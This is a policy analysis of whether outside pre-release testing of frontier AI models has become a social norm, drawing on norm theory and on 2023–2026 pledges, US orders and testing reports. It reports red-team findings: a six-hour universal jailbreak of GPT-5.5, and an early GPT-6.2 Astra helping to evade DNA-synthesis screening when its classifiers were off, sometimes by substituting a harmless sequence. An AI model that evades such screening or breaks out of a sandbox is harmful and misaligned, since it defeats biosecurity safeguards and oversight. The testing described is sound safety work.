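The philosopher G. J. Warnock raised an objection that many legal philosophers accept. In the baseball version that Kaplan discusses, fielders regularly move closer when a weak batter comes up, and players and fans think it a mistake not to, yet no rule of baseball requires it. Two of Hart's defenders, Matthew Kramer and Leslie Green, reply that this is an unwritten rule, though not an official one. Kaplan also rejects the objection.

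Even if Hart's defenders are right, the example shows why criticism is hard to use as evidence of a norm. Critics may think that a developer acted unwisely without thinking that it wronged anyone. Bicchieri makes a similar distinction in *Diagnosing Norms*. Friends may say that you ought to diet, but this is advice given out of concern for you, and they would not punish you for overeating. Criticism of an untested release is evidence of a social norm only if the critics think that the developer owed the test to other people, and not merely that it took a foolish risk with its own product.

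International lawyers also assess conduct and attitude separately. Under the International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a rule of customary law exists when there is a general practice and states accept it as law (*opinio juris*). For example, states usually receive visiting leaders with ceremony, but they do so out of courtesy, so the practice creates no legal duty. Soft law, such as a UN General Assembly resolution, can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, although a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself.

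AI companies cannot create customary international law by testing their models, however regularly they do it. The method lawyers use to identify such law is still useful, because it does not allow anyone to infer a sense of obligation from the number of tests. A social norm requires less than *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires a practice. Developers need only believe that others think they should have their models tested by outsiders.

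### Emergence, cascade and internalization

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how norms spread among states. They divide the process into three stages.

A norm emerges when people called norm entrepreneurs persuade the first states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

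If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade may follow. Early adopters and campaign groups put pressure on the rest, which join to gain legitimacy, to belong or to be well regarded. The last stage, which many norms never reach, is internalization. People take the norm for granted and stop debating it, just as few people now discuss whether women should have the vote.

A tipping point separates the first two stages. Twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, more than 80 years after campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. About 60 countries supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 had backed the treaty by December. In both cases, the tipping point came when about a third of all countries had adopted the norm.

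Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively hypothesize that norms rarely tip before a third of states have adopted them. Under this hypothesis, a norm can pass that mark and still stall, so the acceptance of outside testing by two of five AI developers does not mean the others will follow. Finnemore and Sikkink add that nobody had explained why tipping happens or how to predict it. Their two examples also come from populations of roughly 60 and 180 states. In a group of five, a third is fewer than two companies, and one chief executive's change of mind shifts the share by 20 percentage points.

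Their second hypothesis, which is more useful here, is that some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain may have been critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. By that measure, every frontier developer is critical, since a single untested model could cause the harm that outside testing is meant to prevent.

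A norm can form even if some parties refuse to join. The treaties against land mines and cluster munitions spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and Margarita Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can even help a norm start to spread. But the treaties did not remove the weapons of the countries that stayed out. Similarly, if four of five AI developers shared a norm of outside testing, the public could still be exposed to risks from the fifth.

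The theory also suggests why this norm might spread slowly. Finnemore and Sikkink report arguments that clear and specific norms do better than vague ones, and "outside testing before release" doesn't specify what counts as testing or release. They also discuss the view that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread well, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short. The chain from a skipped test to an injured bystander is long, and most of the catastrophes that testers look for have not happened. The norm could spread quickly after a serious accident that a test would have caught.

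These ideas come from the study of states, whose leaders worry about their standing with other governments and their own citizens. Companies also care about their reputation, but customers can overlook a lot for a better product. Finnemore and Sikkink mention that activists directly pressed McDonald's to give up its clamshell sandwich containers, but they treat this campaign against a company as an exception.

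### Five developers and a free test

Suppose five developers build all the frontier models in a country. A government institute offers to test new models for free, and it regularly finds flaws that the developers missed. All five submit every model before release.

All five developers follow this practice, but it is not a norm. Each would keep submitting its models if the other four stopped, because it would still get useful results free. If one dropped out, the others would not feel wronged, and might even be pleased that a rival was missing out on the help.

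Now suppose the developers' own testing improves until the institute no longer finds anything new. The five keep submitting their models because customers are used to seeing the institute's results, and no developer wants to be the only one without them. Each would stop if the others did. This is a descriptive norm, like a fashion. Bicchieri gives the comparable example of portfolio managers who make similar investments so that none of them looks worse than the rest if the market falls.

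Next, criminals use one of the models to shut down a hospital's computers. The heads of all five companies privately conclude that nobody should release a model without outside testing, but each assumes that the other four still test only for appearances. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Although all five now hold the same moral belief, there is still no social norm, because none of them believes that the others expect outside testing.

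Then the five chief executives appear at a public hearing, and each says that every developer ought to have its models tested. They believe one another. Each company now prefers to wait for the tests, as long as it expects the others to wait and to think that it should too. By Bicchieri's definition, this is a social norm. An outsider would have trouble confirming it, because the companies are doing what they did before and have only added statements that required no sacrifice.

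Finally, the institute falls behind, and testing starts to delay each launch by a month. Four developers wait, but the fifth is losing customers and launches without a test. The other four object, and so do several large customers. The fifth replies that its model was only a minor update and promises to submit the next one. Later that year, a sixth company enters the market and has its first model tested, although no law requires it.

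The developers' responses give the outsider evidence of a norm. If the four developers had shown no concern and the fifth had answered that it no longer found the service useful, the statements at the hearing would have looked like public relations.

If the legislature then made testing compulsory and set a large fine, the norm might survive alongside the law. But it would become harder to detect, because developers might be testing only to avoid the fine.

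### Five tests of whether a norm exists

Researchers cannot directly observe what developers expect of one another. But people who feel bound by a norm tend to explain and justify themselves, and Finnemore and Sikkink point out that this leaves a trail of communication to study. The story of the five developers suggests five signs to look for. The first is necessary for an established norm but fits a mere habit equally well, so telling the two apart depends mostly on the other four.

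1. The practice is general. Most frontier developers have outsiders test most of their new models before release. It is better to count releases than companies, since a developer could have one famous model tested and release ten others without any test. The evidence against would be a leading developer that regularly releases untested models, or widespread testing that begins only after launch. Low compliance would not rule out a norm altogether, because on Bicchieri's definition people may accept a rule and break it when they expect others to. It would rule out an established one.

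2. Others criticise lapses. The critics who matter most are those in the developer's reference network, such as rivals, customers, governments and its own employees. Campaigners who object to everything the company does provide weaker evidence. The most telling case is criticism of a developer that never pledged to test, because its critics cannot be complaining about a broken promise. Silence after a well-known lapse would count against a norm, and so would complaints that concern only the quality of the product. Silence about a lapse that nobody noticed would mean nothing.

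3. Developers that lapse offer excuses and do not deny the duty. When the United States explained why it needed to keep land mines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took the explanation as a sign that it recognised the emerging norm against them. A developer that says its model was too weak to need testing, or that the testers had no time, likewise accepts that it should normally test. One that says it owes outsiders nothing does not, and if its peers accept that answer, the evidence against a norm is strong.

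The excuse "Our rivals don't test either" is harder to classify. Bicchieri notes that people accept this kind of excuse for breaking a social norm but not a moral one. One developer's use of it is consistent with a norm that depends on what others do, but if several developers used it, the norm would probably be collapsing.

People may also evade a norm without openly breaking it. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. A developer that calls a major new model a minor update, or a launch a "preview", may be evading the norm of outside review in a similar way. Such evasion is evidence that the company feels pressure to follow the norm, even though the norm then gives the public no protection.

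4. Developers comply when it costs them. They delay a launch, let testers publish embarrassing results or hold back a model that customers want. If testing shrinks whenever competition intensifies, or happens only when it fits a launch date already fixed, convenience is the better explanation. A costly test can still have a selfish motive, since a company may want to win a government contract or avoid a lawsuit. The cases to look for are those in which no official could have punished the developer and no buyer had made testing a condition.

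5. Newcomers adopt the practice. After 1930, countries gave women the vote even where no domestic movement demanded it, which suggests that they were responding to what other countries did and expected. A new AI developer that arranges outside tests without a contract or a legal duty to do so would be similar evidence, although it might just be copying successful companies. Newcomers that release untested models would count against a general norm, particularly if the established developers regard that as normal. In that case the older companies may have nothing more than an arrangement among themselves.

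## Pledges and voluntary testing agreements, 2023 to 2026

Since July 2023, the leading AI developers have made written promises about outside testing, most of them to governments. The published texts set no penalty for breaking these promises, but the wording still matters because critics can accuse a company of breaking its word only if it promised something definite. The wording also shows what companies and officials were willing to describe publicly as a developer's responsibility.

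### Early commitments at the White House, Bletchley and Seoul

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that their AI systems would undergo internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). As of 2026 this is still one of the industry's plainest promises of outside testing, but it left each company free to choose the experts, decide how long they had and what they could see, and release the system whatever the experts found. The companies also promised to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, but made no specific promise to publish the outside experts' findings.

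The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The signatories were governments, so the declaration did not bind developers. In a separate statement at the summit, governments and several leading developers agreed that both had a role in testing new models before and after release.

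Sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. This was stricter than anything in the 2023 commitments, although each company would set its own limits and judge whether it had met them. The Seoul text was weaker on outside review. Companies would take external evaluations into account where appropriate and explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in their risk assessments. A company could keep this promise without any outside testing, as long as it disclosed that there had been none.

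Governments later put less weight on safety. MeriTalk contrasts the Bletchley text with the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi, which stresses security and voluntary measures led by industry.

### Testing agreements with the American government

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now known as CAISI and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

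Unlike the 2023 commitments, these agreements named the examiner, so a company could no longer satisfy its promise by hiring a lenient consultant. But the announcement did not define a "major" model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier companies.

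In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's instructions. The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, assess them again after deployment and do related research. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments.

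CAISI's announcement does not mention a power to delay or block a release. It describes the changes that result from testing as "voluntary product improvements", which implies that a developer may decline to make them.

British testers had run into the same limit a few weeks earlier. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that other outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not properly test that version itself, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model. The fix may have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account, because an agreement to let a government test a model need not include retesting after the developer makes changes.

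Of the five American developers named at the start of this account, only Meta does not appear in either the 2024 or the 2026 announcement of testing agreements with CAISI.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, less than a month after CAISI's announcement. According to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), he had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry. He thought the rest of the order was practically the same as the draft, and that companies still had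 reason to fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

Section 3 of the order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. It gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. They also determine the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
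2. A developer that wishes to take part asks the government whether a model under development is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property protect the developer.
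4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who will get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was not especially good at hacking. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders also cannot tell which models should have gone through the process.

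The order sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum. It doesn't require the government to finish its tests, publish the result or give the developer a verdict, and it doesn't require the developer to act on the findings. The Congressional Research Service says such a scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

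Section 3 ends with a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. So the order does not let agencies turn the review into a permit on their own. But the clause applies only to Section 3 and does not limit the government's powers under other laws. The administration used one of those laws ten days after Trump signed the order, when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

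A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model will remember that episode. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed system of compulsory approval before release as, in effect, formalising what the Trump administration already does. That overstates the legal position, since a developer can still launch without asking for approval, but it may fairly describe how the choice looks to a company that needs the administration's goodwill. If a company submitted a model for that reason, the submission would be weak evidence of a norm.

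### Thirty days before what?

The order gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Much of the coverage describes this as access to new models up to 30 days before public release. In August, for example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described a programme for sharing models before developers release them to the public. The Congressional Research Service quotes the wording correctly in its summary of the order, but writes of testing "before public release" in its analysis.

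The looser version puts the deadline in the wrong place, though it is not exactly false, since partners normally get a model before the public does. Claude Mythos, which predates the order, shows how far apart the dates can be. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. If the first of them got it in mid-March, a full 30 days of government access would have had to begin in mid-February, before Anthropic's own staff started using the model. If the 30 days were instead counted back from 9 June, when the general public first got a model of this class, government access would have begun on 10 May, roughly two months after the partners' access began.

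The early deadline suits the order's purpose. A model that can find flaws in banking software is already dangerous if a partner is careless or compromised, and the government wants time to protect its own systems. But the deadline leaves two gaps for anyone concerned about the public launch. Developers often keep changing a model and its safeguards while partners are using it, and the order doesn't provide for a second review of the version released to the public. The order also sets no date to count back from if a developer skips the partner stage and sells a model to everyone from the first day, though officials would presumably use the launch date.

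### The framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to write the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they met it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, reported that the details would stay with a select group that might choose to take part. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

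The public knows about the framework's contents only through leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials from several agencies will take part in the reviews. During the 30 days, the models will be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does. These are probably government employees, since the order calls for protection against insider threats as a condition of government access, but Axios does not specify.

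The framework leaves out open-weight models and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. The administration may have had commercial reasons. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, had staff at the meetings, and that Huang had seen Trump and the commerce secretary in Washington the week before. The exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

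Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the results would apply to something like the finished product. GPT-5.5 is an example of what can go wrong when an early version is tested instead. The drawback of testing late is that the developer has little time before launch to retrain the model in response to a finding.

Before the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it may have changed little for companies that were working with CAISI. But firms that nobody had briefed would have to decide whether to opt in to rules they had not seen. Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

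On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the government had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the review. They warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them at the expense of smaller and open-source developers. They also pointed out that Congress was trying to write its own rules for frontier models without knowing the administration's.

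The framework was still unpublished the next day, and the White House had not indicated when it might release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. In early September, Sam Altman voluntarily disclosed that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive".

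Secrecy about the benchmark is easy to justify, since a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass or fail. The case for keeping the rest secret is much weaker, and doing so has a drawback that the coalition did not mention. People can criticise a developer for skipping a review only if they know that the review was due and that it didn't happen. Under this framework they may know neither, so a lapse could draw none of the criticism that usually sustains a norm.

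### The NSA's double role

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. With no qualified outsider to check the work, nobody would catch the agency's mistakes.

The order is less clear on this than the objection suggests. The NSA shares responsibility for developing the benchmark and setting the threshold with the Treasury and CISA, so formally it doesn't set the standard alone. The next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, which could mean the decision about a particular model, the threshold itself, or both. On any of these readings, the NSA helps write the test and makes the final decision on the result, which is enough to support the federation's point.

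The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with government agencies keeping the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. Their money comes largely from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to catch technical errors but less likely to challenge the agency in public. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since no such criteria were public as of 9 October.

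CAISI lost some of its role as the NSA gained one. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing while agencies carried out the order. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's power. CAISI continued to test models out of public view.

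By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that the centre had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics quoted there fear that politics could influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring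 it more money and attention. Developers had promised access to a civilian measurement agency with a record of publishing, and are now dealing with something closer to an arm of the White House.

### Who tests first

The order also bears on a dispute with Britain, where UK AISI relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners and, for the first time, left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

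Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was consistent with the request, but nobody has shown that the request caused it.

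The request fits the wording of the June order quite well. If UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", the order deliberately gives the American government its 30 days first. It was unclear whether UK AISI counts when officials briefed companies in August, and the framework that might contain the answer is secret.

A rule that the Americans test first would not necessarily exclude the British, and Astra suggests that both governments can test the same model before launch. But if American agencies take most of 30 days with a nearly finished model, and the developer wants to launch soon afterwards, UK AISI might get a few days or none. This may be why accounts of the request differ. Politico reported that companies had to wait for the American tests, while the Telegraph described a request not to share models with UK AISI at all before release.

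The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

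Narayan's caution seems justified. The administration did not need a law to interrupt the British tests, and it published no rule when it changed its mind. A developer can keep its promise to a foreign government only as long as its own government does not object, so such promises are a poor basis for any expectation that applies in more than one country.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

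On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

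Companies that train and deploy frontier models agree to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models do not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
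2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Outside review appears only in the third layer, and it is a review of the company's controls. The auditor checks whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer set a filter to catch half of all requests for help with nerve agents, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter operates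 as intended, and the accord would not oblige anyone to ask whether half is enough.

The accord also does not require outsiders to examine any model before release. A company could have its controls audited every January, launch three models between audits, and still keep its promise. It also chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. The four layers contain no promise to publish the auditor's report.

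In other ways, the accord goes further than earlier pledges. It covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the stage when Mythos Preview caused trouble inside Anthropic. A standing auditor might also find weaknesses in monitoring that a week of testing before launch would miss. The accord also makes a board member responsible for following up.

The accord creates no legal requirement and contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes it as a change of direction from the June order, which had set up government scrutiny of models. But the accord did not repeal the order, and a company can be subject to both. The administration sounded stricter a few days later, when its new AI task force said on 9 October that developers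 must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

The table compares what the main texts promise about outside review before release.

| Text | Who made the promise | Outside review before release | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies | Yes, partly by independent experts | Choice of experts, time, access |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Only where appropriate | Whether any outsider takes part |
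| US institute's agreements, August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Access for the institute | Which models are "major" |
| CAISI's agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Evaluation by CAISI | What a developer must do about the findings |
| Order 14409 and its framework, June to August 2026 | Companies that opt in | Government access before other trusted partners get the model | The threshold, who has taken part, the results |
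| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | None specified | Timing, standards, publication |

The most specific promises are between a single company and a government agency, while the pledges companies make jointly and publicly have become vaguer about testing before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies that made the 2023 commitments, signed the accord and have an announced testing agreement with the American institute. Meta has joined the public pledges but has no announced testing agreement, while Microsoft has one but did not sign the accord.

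The accord bears on whether a norm is forming because the six executives described what developers in general owe, as a social norm requires, while most pledges describe only what the signatories will do. The executives declared that "every company" is responsible for developing its technology safely, starting with robust controls at every company training and deploying frontier models. They added that they were committed to the controls and audits whether or not any law required them. This statement was easy for them to make, however, and the duty they endorsed was to have one's controls audited, which a developer can fulfill while still releasing an untested model.

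### Deadlines for the accord

In November, five weeks after the signing, the administration had still not explained how it would check compliance, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*. On 3 December members of the task force met the companies and set some dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. (The White House named SpaceX among the participants, where the accord has xAI; Musk runs both.)

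By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. The White House described the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than the accord's wording. Auditors who read the phrase broadly might examine models as well as controls, but the statement does not tie their work to any release.

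Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no agreed standards for assessing the controls. Each company's own board will conduct the first formal review of its compliance with the accord, and will "aim" to have an independent committee meet for that purpose by the end of January.

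## What developers do before release, and how lapses are received

System cards, evaluators' own reports and surveys show how developers use the freedom the pledges leave them. These sources cover Anthropic and OpenAI in much more detail than their competitors.

### Who tested the latest models

Three outside groups, UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model behind Anthropic's newest flagships before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Like version 5, the model comes in a restricted form, Mythos, and a public form, Fable.

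OpenAI released its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* names four outside examiners. SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested the model's abilities in biology, while UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI published their results in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on launch day, so the testing almost certainly began earlier.

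The table's rows for the other developers rely on the external testing indicator in the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 AI Safety Index. Those rows are about a year old, and practice may have changed since. "No mention" means the institute found no statement about outside testing. Somebody may still have tested the model privately, and the index doesn't record any developer as saying that its model had no outside testing.

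| Model | Outside examiners | Before release? | Risks examined | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design | Yes | Automation of AI research (METR) | METR's findings in the system card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | SecureBio, Sequitur Research, UK AISI, Irregular | Yes for SecureBio, almost certainly for the others | Biology, cyberattacks | Results in the system card; separate reports by SecureBio and UK AISI |
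| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Several groups, names not disclosed | Yes, by Google's account | Autonomy, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harm to society | Google's own summary |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Names not disclosed | Yes, by xAI's account | Not listed in the index | Evaluators may publish after company review |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | No mention | | | |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Yes, by Z.ai's account | General safety, scheming, cyberattacks | Evaluators may publish after release |
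| R1 (DeepSeek) | No mention | | | |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | No mention | | | |

The index covers eight developers and assesses Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and GPT-5 for OpenAI. Four of the five American developers and one of the three Chinese developers reported some outside testing, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai named a tester. OpenAI named nine, including CAISI, UK AISI and Microsoft's red team.

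Meta promised in 2023 that independent experts would do part of its testing. The public can't tell whether Meta kept this promise for Llama 4, because there is no mention of such testing. The same gap is more serious for Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 than for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, because Meta and DeepSeek published their models' weights and cannot take them back.

### How far to trust a scorecard

The institute compared developers' practices with the outside-testing provisions of the EU's Code of Practice, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. This method works well when readers can check the answers. xAI said that one tester had more than five weeks with Grok 4 and that its outside testers could use a helpful-only version. If so, xAI gave a tester more time than OpenAI, whose longest test of GPT-5 lasted between two and three weeks, and gave testers more access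 than Google, which offered only an interface with the safety filters off. But xAI did not name its testers, so readers cannot ask them whether its account is accurate. A scorecard built on such answers can rank a company that describes its testing too favorably above one that names its testers and reports a short test.

The answers also show who controls the findings. Google paid its outside testers and let them choose their methods, but Google employees rated the severity of what they found and wrote the reports. OpenAI required approval before evaluators published anything from pre-release testing and had the final say on what went into its system cards. Z.ai reported the most liberal terms, with no limit on the number of requests testers could make and no approval needed to publish after the model's release. However, its examiner is subordinate to China's Ministry of Industry and Information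 Technology, so it isn't independent of the government, even if it is independent of the company.

The companies also differ on timing. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 after the company had put the model into broad internal use. xAI and Z.ai said that their outside tests came before broad internal use, the order that METR's argument about internal dangers supports.

Another kind of scorecard relies only on developers' documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, on transparency and on how far a reader can verify them. This method avoids flattering survey answers, but a well-written card can still describe a weak test.

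### A finding that changed the model

A finding by an outside tester, SecureBio, led OpenAI to repair GPT-6.2 Astra before launch. SecureBio received the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and got updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

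Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get around this screening. OpenAI's models are supposed to refuse such requests, and separate classifiers should block them if the model does not. When SecureBio switched off the classifiers on earlier pre-release versions of OpenAI's models, the models still refused every request in the test. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although the same help might have worked for the dangerous sequence.

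After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the classifiers would probably have stopped ordinary users anyway. The repair matters when someone gets past the classifiers or when OpenAI turns them off for trusted customers.

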